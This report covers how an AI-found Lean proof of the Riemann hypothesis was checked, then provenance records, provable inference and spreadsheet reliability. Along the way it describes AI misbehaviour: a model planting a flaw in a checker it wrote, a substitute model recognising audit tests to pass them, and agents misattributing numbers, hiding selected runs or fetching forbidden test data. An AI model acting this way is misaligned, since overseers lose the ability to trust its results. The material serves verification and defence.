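The archive has 175,187 modules, as Lean calls its files. Sutherland had compiled all of them without an error by 16:43 UTC on the day of release, and dozens of other people soon reported the same. Compiling the archive requires a powerful computer. Jay (2026), in the Chinese article *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports a compile time of 21 hours on a high-end Amazon cloud machine.

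Compiling shows that the archive is complete and that Lean finds no errors in it. It also runs the author's code on somebody else's computer. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-written proofs with code written to mislead, whatever the author's intentions. A volunteer therefore repeated the build in a sandbox with no network access.

The later checks mostly used the exported proof, which contains no code to run, so hostile code in the source could not interfere with them. The export is 61.6 gigabytes uncompressed. Sutherland published its SHA-256 hash, which begins 5ea74b91. The hash is a 64-character fingerprint computed from the whole file. Changing even one character of the file would almost certainly change the hash, and nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash, so people can compare hashes to confirm that they checked the same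 proof. The sandboxed build produced exactly the same export as the original.

Once the export exists, whether the proof is accepted no longer depends on the 17 million lines of source. If the exported file contains a valid proof of the right statement, the theorem is true regardless of what happened during compilation.

### Matching the statement and checking the proof

To test whether the code proved the right statement, the community put the statement in a challenge file that imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a comparison mode in con-leche, one of Lean's verified kernels, both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it. The comparison has to cover everything the statement depends on, because a theorem about a redefined zeta function could look identical on screen. Sutherland's challenge export, which includes the four additional theorems, contains 51,692 declarations (such as definitions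 and theorems), and its hash matched that of an export from another project. Sutherland also found that all 8,322 compiled Mathlib files were byte-for-byte identical to the official copies.

Lean's list of the axioms used by the theorems contains only the three standard ones. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a proof pick a member from any non-empty collection, and the third lets it treat related objects as one, just as 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction. If the author had filled a gap in a proof with Lean's placeholder "sorry", an extra axiom would have appeared in the list.

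Several kernels then checked the proof itself. The table gives the main checks, including the reading of the statement.

| Check | What it rules out | Who or what ran it | Time | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the statement | A formal statement that differs from Riemann's | Experts in Lean and number theory | Mostly before the proof existed | Mistakes that every reader missed |
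| Compiling 175,187 modules | Missing or broken files | Sutherland and dozens of others | 21 hours on one cloud machine | What the code proves, and from which axioms |
| Listing the axioms | Gaps and extra assumptions | Lean, for Sutherland and Rubinstein | No time published | Hostile code that falsifies the list |
| Comparing Mathlib's files | A doctored library | Sutherland | No time published | Mistakes in Mathlib itself |
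| Comparing the statements | A proof of some other theorem | Comparator and con-leche | Under 4 minutes for con-leche on 64 threads, including the proof | Whether the challenge says what people want |
| Replaying every module | Results that bypassed the kernel | Lean's official kernel | Finished about 94 minutes after compiling | Bugs in that kernel |
| Second kernel | Bugs found only in the official kernel | nanoda | 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80 threads | Bugs that both kernels have |
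| Third kernel | Bugs in the first two that it lacks | lean4lean | Finished at about 21:55 UTC on 20 November | Bugs it shares with the official kernel |
| Verified kernel | Programming mistakes in the checker | con-leche, which accepted 1,468,418 declarations | 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads | Faults in Lean's compiler or runtime |
| Rust version of con-leche | Faults found only in Lean's compiler or runtime | con-ron | Accepted by 21 November | Matching faults on both sides |

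Not every run succeeded at first. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 stopped without a verdict because they did not support one of the proof's data types, a *reflexive inductive type* (for example, a tree in which each node can have a separate branch for every natural number). A checker should decline when it encounters something it does not support, because guessing could make it unsound, and declining is not evidence against the proof. A newer version of con-leche supports the type and accepted the proof. Five modules also exceeded lean4lean's default step limit and passed once Sutherland raised it.

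The official kernel took the longest to check the export because it uses only one thread. The communities' certificate lists it among the programs that had checked the exported proof by 21 November. According to Maier, however, the runs on Sutherland's page still had no verdict on the morning of 22 November, and Buzzard had said he was waiting for the comparator run. Someone else may have finished a run earlier. The official kernel had already accepted every compiled module on the first day, so there was little reason to doubt the proof while these runs were unfinished.

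### Claude's part in the checks

Claude helped find the proof and wrote con-leche under Joachim Breitner's supervision. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic had a commercial interest in good news, since its shares had begun trading the day before the release. Alpöge denied that this explained the timing.

Claude's part in finding the proof is harmless. A valid proof stays valid whoever wrote it and whatever they hoped to gain.

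The model's part in writing con-leche would be a serious problem if con-leche were the only checker, because a model could leave a flaw in the checker and exploit it in the proof. Here, the flaw would also have to get past con-leche's own soundness proof, which the official kernel checked, and the false proof would have to pass the official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. That is very unlikely, although the false Collatz proof in July showed that two separately written kernels can fail together. Con-leche's comparison mode has less protection, because the soundness proof de Moura describes is about what the kernel accepts, not whether two statements match. The separate comparator tool covers this weakness.

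The weakest point is how people learn the results. Someone who reads "accepts" on Sutherland's page relies on a run that an AI agent, Claude, carried out. An agent can check the wrong file or misread a log without intending to deceive, and Rubinstein's results do not fully remove this worry because he used the same agent. Repeating the checks without Claude would remove it. Sutherland published the files, hashes and commands, and anyone with a 64-thread machine and about 50 gigabytes of memory can build con-leche in about two minutes and run the check in under four. An institution with a lot at stake should have an employee type those commands.

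### The 76,000-line version

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. Volunteers had already tried to shrink the original by automatically deleting code that the final theorems did not use. Jay reports that this could remove only about 8%, and that the trimmed version never compiled. Sernau's group instead rewrote the proof in about 76,000 lines. With Mathlib already compiled, the new version builds in one to two hours on a 12-core computer with 24 gigabytes of memory.

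Rubinstein confirmed the compact edition on 26 November. All 794 modules compiled, and the theorems used the same three axioms. Comparator matched all five statements and ran six kernel checks, two of them with versions of Lean's own kernel. All six accepted the proof after five hours. Rubinstein's computing cluster does not allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same result.

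The new, shorter proof has the same statements as the original, so if it is valid, the theorems hold even if somebody later finds a fault in the long proof. Because it rewrites the original argument, it is not independent evidence in the way a different proof would be. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read the short proof in 380 hours, or nine and a half working weeks, compared with 42 years for the original.

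### Accepting the proof without understanding it

Even a reader who spent those weeks on the code might not understand why the hypothesis is true. Maier writes that nobody, including Alpöge, can explain the whole argument. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the length of a written version as 60,000 pages. Alpöge had said it was more than 250,000 pages, but later called this a joke.

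*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) already gives the broad outline. The hard part uses much of modern number theory to show that certain sums over prime numbers stay below a limit throughout arbitrarily distant ranges. If zeta had a zero with real part greater than 1/2, this limit could not hold. The nontrivial zeros are symmetrical about the line with real part 1/2, so none can lie on the other side. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide with AI models from three companies, but it reduces the hard part to thirteen hypotheses and does not fully prove any of them.

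Acceptance is enough for some purposes. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now use them without that assumption. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that acceptance alone is not enough, because proofs are special in giving people reasons to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In principle, a mathematician can go through a proof alone, understand its ideas and pass them on. Even someone who reruns every check on millions of lines of Lean learns only that the programs accepted the proof.

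De Toffoli and Duede concede that mathematicians often rely on one another in practice, and that proofs written by people contain gaps and small mistakes. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes an example from the day of Alpöge's release. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and another mathematician had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it. A proof that people can read is easier to learn from, but that does not make it more likely to be right.

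The better argument for understanding the proof is that mathematicians will need to understand it to extend it. The Lean proof covers zeta and Dirichlet L-functions, but many other L-functions have their own Riemann hypothesis. To extend the proof to those, mathematicians or AI systems need to know which steps depend on special features of the Dirichlet case, and a checker's acceptance does not provide that information. Scott Aaronson, whose reaction Torres also summarises, expects extracting the ideas to take years. As with the Navier–Stokes paper, any written explanation will need its own review.

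## Recording where every part of the output came from

Mathematicians could accept the proof of the Riemann hypothesis without knowing how Claude found it, because a kernel can check a finished proof on its own. But most reports make claims about the world, such as that a hospital fridge was cold enough, which a kernel cannot check from the text. A reader who doubts such a claim has to trace it back to a measurement, through everything that people and programs did to the data.

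### One number in a report

Suppose an AI agent writes a hospital's monthly report on vaccine storage. The vaccines must stay between 2 and 8 °C, and according to the October report, the fridge never rose above 7.6 °C. A logger in the fridge took a reading every five minutes, 8,928 in all. The agent's script removed faulty readings, a query found the highest of the rest, and the agent copied it into a table and then into the sentence. A provenance record for the 7.6 °C figure covers every step from the logger to the sentence.

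| Link | What the record contains | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Raw file | Logger's serial number and calibration certificate, period covered, hash of the file, signature of the technician who downloaded it | Check the hash and signature, but not repeat October |
| Cleaning script | Hashes of the script, the raw file and the cleaned file, and the version of the programming language | Read the rules, run the script again and compare hashes |
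| Query | Text of the query, database version, hash of the cleaned file, and the answer | Run the query again |
| Table | The query result behind each cell, and the rounding rule | Recalculate the cell |
| Sentence | The cell it relies on, the model's version, prompt and settings, and the person who approved it | Compare the number, unit, period and meaning with the cell |

The hash is the same kind of fingerprint that volunteers used to compare copies of the Riemann export. If it matches, the reader has exactly the file that the script read. A digital signature also shows who vouches for the file. The technician's computer calculates the signature from the hash and a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed the file, but not that its readings are right.

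The hospital could still replace the October file later and sign the replacement. An append-only log would expose the change. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so changing one entry alters every later hash, and anyone who saved the latest hash can detect the difference. Large logs arrange the hashes in a tree, where each hash is computed from the two below it, up to a single root. A reader can confirm that an entry is one of 1,048,576 in the log using 20 hashes. A dishonest operator could show different logs to different people, so readers need to compare roots with each other.

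Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose using such a log for AI outputs that come with a formal proof. Before acting on an output, an institution commits in the log to the query, specification, output, proof, checker version and time, so it cannot claim afterwards that it relied on something else.

The last link is the hardest to repeat, because a model may write a different sentence each time. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, recommends recording the exact model version, date of access, system prompt, sampling settings and random seeds. Software should record these automatically during the work, since nobody can reconstruct 10,000 overnight experiments from memory. Mo adds that no major journal requires authors to submit such records.

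### Standards for data, software and media

W3C PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium published in 2013, gives different programs a shared vocabulary for these records. It distinguishes entities (such as a file), activities (such as a run of the script) and agents (such as the technician). A fixed set of relations connects them, so a record can link the cleaning run to the raw file it used and the cleaned file it generated. Scientific workflow software uses PROV, as does the provenance section of FHIR, a common format for exchanging health records. PROV does not require signatures, so someone can easily write a false record.

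Software developers need stronger evidence, because attackers have repeatedly inserted malicious code somewhere between a program's source and the file that users install. With in-toto, a system that began at New York University, a project's owner signs a plan that lists each step and who may perform it. Whoever performs a step signs the hashes of its input and output files. A checker then confirms that each step started from the files the previous one produced.

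SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which Google proposed in 2021, grades how hard it is to forge a record of how a program was built. Build level 1 requires only that a record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it, and level 3 requires the service to keep the signing key out of reach of the project's own build scripts. The JavaScript package registry npm has accepted signed build records since 2023, and the Python registry PyPI has accepted them since 2024.

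In December 2024, attackers got into the build process of Ultralytics, a popular Python library for recognising objects in images, and hid a cryptocurrency miner in two releases. Both releases came with valid build records, which correctly stated that the project's own build process had produced them. The attackers then used a stolen access token to upload two more malicious releases without such records. Python's usual installer does not check for them, so it installed these releases too.

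Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, in 2021 to create a similar standard for photographs, video and audio. A camera or program attaches a signed record of how the file was made and edited. Leica, Sony and Nikon have built this into cameras, Google has built it into its Pixel 10 phones, and OpenAI adds it to generated images. In September 2025, a photographer used the multiple-exposure mode of a Nikon Z6III to make it sign an image from another camera. Nikon suspended its C2PA service and revoked the certificates.

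C2PA records also get lost easily. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with its record intact to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin. A missing record is therefore weak evidence that a picture is fake, and will remain so until most genuine pictures have one.

### Calibration chains and their uncertainty

Measurement scientists have the oldest working model of provenance. They call a result *traceable* if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, with each calibration contributing to the result's uncertainty. The hospital's logger has such a chain. A calibration laboratory compared the logger with a reference thermometer, which a national measurement institute had compared with its own standards.

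Each source of error has a *standard uncertainty*, which is roughly the typical size of the error. For the logger, plausible figures are:

| Source of error | Standard uncertainty | Square |
|---|---|---|
| Institute's calibration of the reference thermometer | 0.01 °C | 0.0001 |
| Laboratory's calibration of the logger | 0.10 °C | 0.0100 |
| Drift of the logger since then | 0.20 °C | 0.0400 |
| Rounding to the nearest 0.1 °C | 0.03 °C | 0.0009 |
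| All together | √0.0510 = 0.23 °C | 0.0510 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so the correct method is to add the squares of the uncertainties and take the square root of the total. Adding the uncertainties directly would give 0.34 °C, which is too large. Doubling the unrounded result gives a range of 7.6 ± 0.45 °C, which should contain the true temperature about 95% of the time. The top of that range, 8.05 °C, is slightly above the limit, so the fridge may have been too warm even though the reading has a complete record.

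The calculation also shows that the logger is the link to improve. Calibrating it more often, so that the drift fell to 0.10 °C, would narrow the range to ± 0.29 °C and lower its upper end to 7.89 °C. A perfect national standard would make no visible difference. If two errors shared a cause, such as a warm room that affected both calibrations, they would not cancel, and the combined uncertainty would be larger.

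PROV, in-toto, SLSA and C2PA do not require a record to indicate how far a cleaning script's rules might have shifted the result, so a record can identify the script precisely and still omit this information.

### After an unverifiable link

Suppose three AI agents share the work on the fridge report, and the first deletes readings it classifies as faulty without keeping a script. Anyone can run the second agent's query on the cleaned file and get the same 7.6 °C. This shows that the query processed the file correctly, but not that the file was correctly derived from the logger's readings. The table and the sentence are based on the same file, so the same doubt applies to them.

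*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) proves that in any chain of agents, once one agent's work cannot be verified, no later output can be traced to a legitimate start, even if every later agent is fully verifiable. Signatures do not solve this, because a compromised agent can run the wrong model and correctly sign its output. Zhou recommends a checkpoint at the unverifiable agent, such as a human review, secure hardware or a second run of the step.

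The theorem concerns only where a result came from, so the claim can still be established in other ways. If the raw file survives, a clerk can clean it again with a written rule and start a new provenance chain. If the output comes with a certificate that a sound checker accepts, the gap in the original chain does not matter.

A verifier can check an agent's step by replaying it, running the same model on the same input and comparing the results. This works only if the model's outputs are repeatable. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers and found that repeated outputs of Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 matched in 98.7% of their characters, while those of Kimi K2.5 matched in 16.9%. Outputs from different providers' models matched in 11.4% on average, so a replay would barely distinguish Kimi K2.5 from a substitute.

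Repeated replays let an auditor estimate a limit on how often a substitute model could misbehave. If a model passes all n replays on randomly chosen prompts, the auditor can be 99% confident that it deviates on at most 1 − 0.01^(1/n) of such prompts. That limit is about 9% after 50 passes and just under 1% after 500. The calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones, and a substitute that recognised the tests could pass them all.

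### Proving which model produced an output

Replay also requires access to the model, which customers of a closed model don't have. Some processors can run a program in a protected area, hash its code and sign the hash with a key from the manufacturer. Customers can use this signed statement, called a hardware *attestation*, to check which program and model ran.

The method is fast, but Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next* that it shifts trust to the manufacturer's keys and firmware and works only on certain chips. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation keys from recent Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing under $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the server, which a model provider has. A receipt that the provider signs itself is weaker still, because the provider is the party that might be cheating.

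A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust a chip. As Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the provider first publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint that ties the provider to one set of model weights (the numbers the model learned in training). The provider then proves that each reply came from those weights. Most of a language model's computation consists of sums of products, which a protocol called *sumcheck* can verify.

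In a tiny example, the provider claims that f(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy adds up to 11 over the four cases in which x and y are each 0 or 1:

1. The provider sends the formula 2 + 7x, supposedly the sum over both values of y. The checker puts in x = 0 and x = 1, gets 2 and 9, and confirms that they add up to 11.
2. The checker picks a random number for x, say 5. The formula gives 37.
3. The provider sends 11 + 15y, supposedly f(5, y). The checker puts in y = 0 and y = 1, gets 11 and 26, and confirms that they add up to 37.
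4. The checker picks a random number for y, say 4. The formula gives 71, and the checker confirms that f(5, 4) is also 71.

If the true total were not 11, the provider would have to send a false formula in step 1. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so the false formula and the true one will almost certainly differ at a point chosen at random from a huge range. The provider would then need another false formula in step 3, and step 4 would almost certainly reveal it. A sum of a billion terms needs only about 30 rounds. The last step requires a value that depends on the weights, which the provider supplies along with evidence that it fits the commitment. For functions that are awkward to express as sums, the provider proves that each input and output pair appears in a fixed table. A *zero-knowledge* proof also hides the weights.

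These proofs have become much faster to produce. According to Xia and colleagues' review, the earlier system zkLLM took close to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves the computation of Qwen2.5-32B on 4,096 tokens (pieces of words) in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation itself, and one for a request of this size costs 6.4 cents and takes up about 141 megabytes. The proof does not hide the model's weights, so it mainly suits auditors and models whose weights are public.

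Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, which could reveal that a routing service had secretly substituted a cheaper model. According to Solberg, its proofs for a model with 400 billion parameters (about 16 billion active for each token) take up about 19 megabytes per request and hide the weights. Song reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as ordinary processing of the same text. By default, a proof checks a single token, and it does not cover random sampling.

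Both systems' proofs cover an integer version of the model, so a customer who wants a proof has to accept that version's answers. The systems use integers because floating-point results can change with the hardware and how it groups requests. In one test, Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B picked a different most likely token from the original at 13.7% of positions, but its integer versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard benchmarks.

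Checking only samples of the computation takes less time than proving all of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports committing to a complete record of a run in 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof for a 7-billion-parameter model took 388 seconds. Song's method samples the computation of the model the provider actually runs, but at the method's default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass.

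Even a full proof covers only the weights behind the commitment. In *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), the verifier accepts whenever some weights fit the commitment and make the declared architecture produce the output. A provider could therefore commit to weights that leave most of a large network doing nothing useful. Anyone can recompute the commitment from public weights, but for closed models an auditor would have to examine the weights the provider committed to.

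For the fridge report, proving which model wrote the sentence would add little, because it is easier to check the number by running the query again. Such proofs are more valuable when people rely on a particular model's judgement, for example after testing its safety or its accuracy as a reviewer.

### Research reports that cite their own work

AI research agents increasingly attach a source to each sentence. Kosmos, an agent from Edison Scientific, works on a data set for up to 12 hours. In an average run, it executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers. Every statement in its reports cites either a paper or a notebook with the code and its results. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) had experts check 102 statements from three reports.

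The experts judged 79.4% of the statements accurate. Accuracy was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on literature, but only 57.9% for statements that combined the two, which implies that 11 of 19 were correct. The experts did not see the cited code or papers and had to find their own evidence, so these figures do not measure how often the citations supported the statements. The lower accuracy of the combined statements is plausible, because an interpretation can go beyond what its sources support even when both are correct.

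A later study, *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026), examined the connection between numbers and their sources in papers by nine AI agents that had each tackled 15 open research problems. People labelled a sample of the numbers in 18 of these papers. Of 53 numbers without proper support, 47 existed in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, quantity or run. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimate this share at 81%. One paper reported that a method multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, but 1.57 was the duration of a step in seconds.

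Searching the files for each number is therefore a poor test, and it accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It then repeats the search with ten slightly different decoy numbers, such as 0.4573 and 0.4593 for 0.4583. If a decoy matches equally well, the real number's match could be a coincidence, so the checker does not certify that number.

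Of the 85 numbers that the checker certified, 78 were traceable. But it certified only 23% of all the numbers, and most of the rest were traceable too, so an uncertified number should be checked further but not presumed unsupported. A language model given the same evidence recognised nearly all of the traceable numbers but also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones. Of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted, 51 were traceable.

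How an agent organises its records affects how many errors others can find. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves its code, data and reasoning after every step, so a separate AI auditor can return to any point. The researchers took 50 claims from one of the system's projects and altered 25 to make them false. With these records, the auditor scored 0.965 on a scale that penalises both missed errors and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.268 when it had only the report.

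Auditors did worse with records from Kosmos and from an ordinary coding agent. One altered Kosmos claim gave a data set's coverage as 58.7% instead of 44.3%, and only three of six auditors noticed. The record contained the correct figure, but the relevant summary only pointed to another file.

The structured records also helped human reviewers. Four people had an hour with a paper, its code and an AI auditor that could access the full record, and they found an average of 3.5 planted errors each. Four others who had only the paper and the code found an average of 0.25. The groups were tiny, but the difference is large. Each planted error contradicted the record, so the experiment shows that good records help reviewers catch misreporting, but it does not test whether they help reviewers spot a badly designed study.

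### Tools that trace claims back to sources

*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) turns such tracing into a list of checks for an AI reviewer. The reviewer must compare reported values with the raw result files, confirm that each cited paper exists, and read the paper to see whether it supports the claim. The last check matters most for ordinary readers, because a citation to a real paper looks the same whether or not the paper supports the claim.

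Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) describes a tool that would extend this to any claim on the internet. It would split a text into single claims, trace each citation back through its sources to the original data, and show the reader the whole chain with a reliability score for each link. It could also detect circular citations, in which an article cites a report that took the figure from the same article. Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle, but expects errors to accumulate when a language model judges link after link. Reliability scores are also partly a matter of opinion. A simpler version that only shows the cited passage next to the claim would avoid most of these problems.

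Tracing tools also need to handle corrections. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes storing a claim, its evidence and the result of each check as separate records. If somebody later refutes the claim, the system adds the refutation and keeps the old entry, so people who relied on the claim can learn that it failed.

### Origin is not correctness

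A provenance record can show that a process ran as described, but the result can still be wrong if the process didn't suit the question. Suppose the hospital's cleaning script deletes every reading above 8 °C as a sensor fault, because the agent that wrote it had seen brief spikes when staff opened the fridge door. On 14 October, the cooling fails for three hours and the fridge reaches 12 °C. The script deletes the 36 readings from that period, and the query returns 7.6 °C.

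Every hash in the record matches, every signature is valid, and every rerun gives 7.6 °C, but the sentence is still false and the vaccines may be spoiled. A second signature or a proof that the stated model wrote the report would not help, because the whole chain correctly applied a bad rule. Someone has to check from outside the chain, by reading the rule, plotting the raw file or comparing it with a second thermometer. The records for the malicious Ultralytics releases had the same weakness, since they correctly named a build process that the attackers had corrupted.

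A result can also be right without any record of its origin. Mo recalls the chemist August Kekulé, who claimed to have discovered the structure of benzene in a dream. Chemists accepted the structure because of the evidence for it. Mo concludes that records of AI research should preserve which data support which conclusion, and that the model's inner workings don't need to be interpretable for this purpose.

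Provenance still makes errors easier to find and correct. A reader who doubts the fridge report can go straight to a short script, and anyone who notices the bad rule can use the records to find every other report that used it. Provenance helped Queen and colleagues when an auditor discovered that their system had downloaded test data it was not supposed to access. They found the round in which this happened, restored the project to an earlier state and continued with stricter controls.

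This benefit depends on the record being complete, and an agent that writes its own record can leave things out. Alfaqeeh and colleagues mention InnovationEval, a study in which agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each data set, and said little or nothing about the selection. Each number could be traced to a real run and still exaggerate how well the method works. To prevent this, the software around the agent has to log every run as it starts, including those the agent later discards.

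## When a summary, a statistic or a spreadsheet can be relied on

Complete logs only help people who open them, and most people who act on an analysis see only a figure, a spreadsheet or a page of text. A common reassurance is that people have always worked this way. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has traditionally collected roughly 100,000 prices and rents a month for its consumer price index. Neither the central bankers who watch the index nor the tens of millions of people whose Social Security pensions rise with it have ever seen those prices. If it is reasonable to act on the index, it might seem just as reasonable to act on an AI system's summary of a million unseen lines.

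The comparison holds only if the summary has the features that make the index dependable. The bureau publishes its formula and does not adjust it to suit a particular month's prices. It picks shops and goods by random sampling, so a supermarket chain cannot submit only the prices that fell. It keeps the individual prices, so another statistician can repeat the calculation. It also estimates the sampling error, which is how much the index would typically change if the bureau had picked other shops and goods. For the monthly change in prices, this error is only a few hundredths of a percentage point.

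### Different data with the same summary

Even a correct calculation on accurate data can mislead. In 1973, the statistician Francis Anscombe published four datasets, each with 11 pairs of numbers, x and y. In all four, the average of x is 9, the average of y is 7.50, the correlation is 0.82 and the best-fitting line is y = 3 + 0.5x. On a chart, the first dataset is a scatter of points around that line, while the second forms a smooth curve. In the third, ten points lie on a line with a different slope and the eleventh is far above it. In the fourth, x is 8 for ten of the points and 19 for the eleventh, so the slope depends entirely on that one point.

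In 2017, Justin Matejka and George Fitzmaurice wrote a program that produces such datasets on demand. It moves points a little at a time and keeps only the moves that leave the summary figures unchanged to two decimal places. It can turn a cloud of points into a star or a dinosaur. Anyone who knows which figures a reader will look at could use the same method, including an AI system that developers reward for hitting those figures.

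The figure therefore has to suit the decision. Suppose the vaccine fridge that reached 12 °C for three hours in October stayed at 5 °C for the rest of the month. The failure would raise the monthly average by only 0.03 °C, so a report of the average alone would look normal. The maximum would show the failure, as long as nobody had deleted the warm readings.

### When an interested party chooses the data

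In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared journal articles with US Food and Drug Administration records for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, which drug companies had registered with the agency. The agency judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published in a way that made them look positive. Doctors who relied on journals would have seen positive results in 94% of the trials they read about, while the true share across all the trials was 51%.

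Rechecking the arithmetic in the published papers would not have revealed the missing trials. Turner's group could find them only because the companies had to register their trials with the agency before knowing the results. An automatic log of every run gives the same protection against an AI agent that reports only its best model.

### How often spreadsheets are wrong

In 2010, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that advanced economies with public debt above 90% of GDP had shrunk by an average of 0.1% a year since the Second World War. Politicians cited the work to argue for spending cuts. Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, could not reproduce the figure from public data, and in 2013 he obtained the spreadsheet from Reinhart and Rogoff. One formula stopped five rows too early and left out five countries, including Belgium, whose economy had grown by 2.6% a year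 while its debt was above 90% of GDP. Adding Belgium would have raised the average by 0.3 percentage points.

Most of the remaining difference came from deliberate choices. Reinhart and Rogoff gave every country equal weight, so a single bad year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in Britain. They also left out some early post-war years. Herndon and two colleagues calculated average growth of 2.2% at high debt, which was still lower than growth at lower debt. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the formula error but defended their weighting. A program can find a formula that stops too early, but people have to read and argue about a weighting rule, and outsiders could not do that until one of them had the spreadsheet.

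A spreadsheet can also lose data before any calculation starts. Between 25 September and 2 October 2020, England's daily figures omitted 15,841 positive COVID-19 tests. Public Health England was loading laboratory results into an old Excel format that holds at most 65,536 rows, and the software dropped the rest. Patients received their results, but contact tracers did not get them in time. The economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber later linked the delay to more than 125,000 additional infections. Checking the number of records loaded against a *control total*, the number the laboratories sent, would have exposed the loss on the first day.

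Excel can also change data without losing any. It turns the gene name SEPT2 into the date 2 September. In 2016, Mark Ziemann and colleagues found such errors in 704 of 3,597 genetics papers that came with Excel gene lists, or about 20%. The finding was widely reported, but a follow-up in 2021 found errors in 31% of papers. By then, the committee that names human genes had started renaming the affected genes, and SEPT2 is now SEPTIN2. Renaming should work better than warnings because it doesn't depend on people watching for errors.

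Spreadsheet mistakes are common. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, collected 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, 3.9% of the cells were wrong. Even a much lower rate is a problem when a final figure depends on many cells. If each of 100 cells has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Experience seems to help less than people expect. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), an earlier review, describes an experiment in which business students with at least 250 hours of practice made errors about as often as beginners.

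Professional inspectors, who spent days on each spreadsheet, found errors in 94% of the 85 working spreadsheets in Panko's collection, though a spreadsheet with an error does not necessarily give a misleading answer. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2008), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, had earlier found errors in 0.8% to 1.8% of formula cells, depending on how an error was defined. When they traced the consequences in 25 spreadsheets, they found that many errors changed nothing, others affected unimportant parts, and some had a large effect on key results.

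Inspection is also less effective than it feels. In nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, people who searched a spreadsheet for errors found about 60% of them. Omissions are particularly hard to notice. In one of Panko's exercises, participants calculated a bid for building a wall. Two workers would spend three eight-hour days on it at $10 an hour each, plus 20% for benefits, so labour would cost $576. Adding $480 for brick and a 30% profit margin gives a bid of $1,372.80. Many participants left out one of the numbers. Leaving out the second worker gives a bid of $998.40, which looks just as plausible.

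### How accurate AI-built spreadsheets are

In *Spreadsheet Modeling Experiments Using GPTs on Small Problem Statements*, Grossman, Chen and Datuashvili (2026) gave the wall exercise to a tool based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. One attempt produced a spreadsheet that they would have congratulated a student on. Another, with a slightly different prompt, produced a file that Excel had to repair, with some formulas wrong and others missing. Grossman and colleagues could tell the two apart because they already knew the answer. They point out that people usually build spreadsheets for problems that nobody has modelled before, and so have no known answers to test them against.

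Newer agents are far more capable, but their accuracy still depends on whether one counts cells or whole spreadsheets. In *SpreadsheetBench 2* (June 2026), a benchmark based on real company data, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 77% of the required cells right but only 35% of the tasks. When it had to find and repair errors without being told where they were, it succeeded 12% of the time.

*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 agents on building 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch, the hardest of which would take an experienced modeller an estimated 33 hours. The top agent, GPT-6 Astra working in OpenAI's Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. To pass, a spreadsheet had to give correct answers and be clear and easy to modify. On correctness alone, the best result was 59% for tasks of medium difficulty or above and 45% for hard ones. The top score on Vals AI's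 *Excel Modeling Benchmark* is higher, at 76.7% for Claude Fable 5.1.

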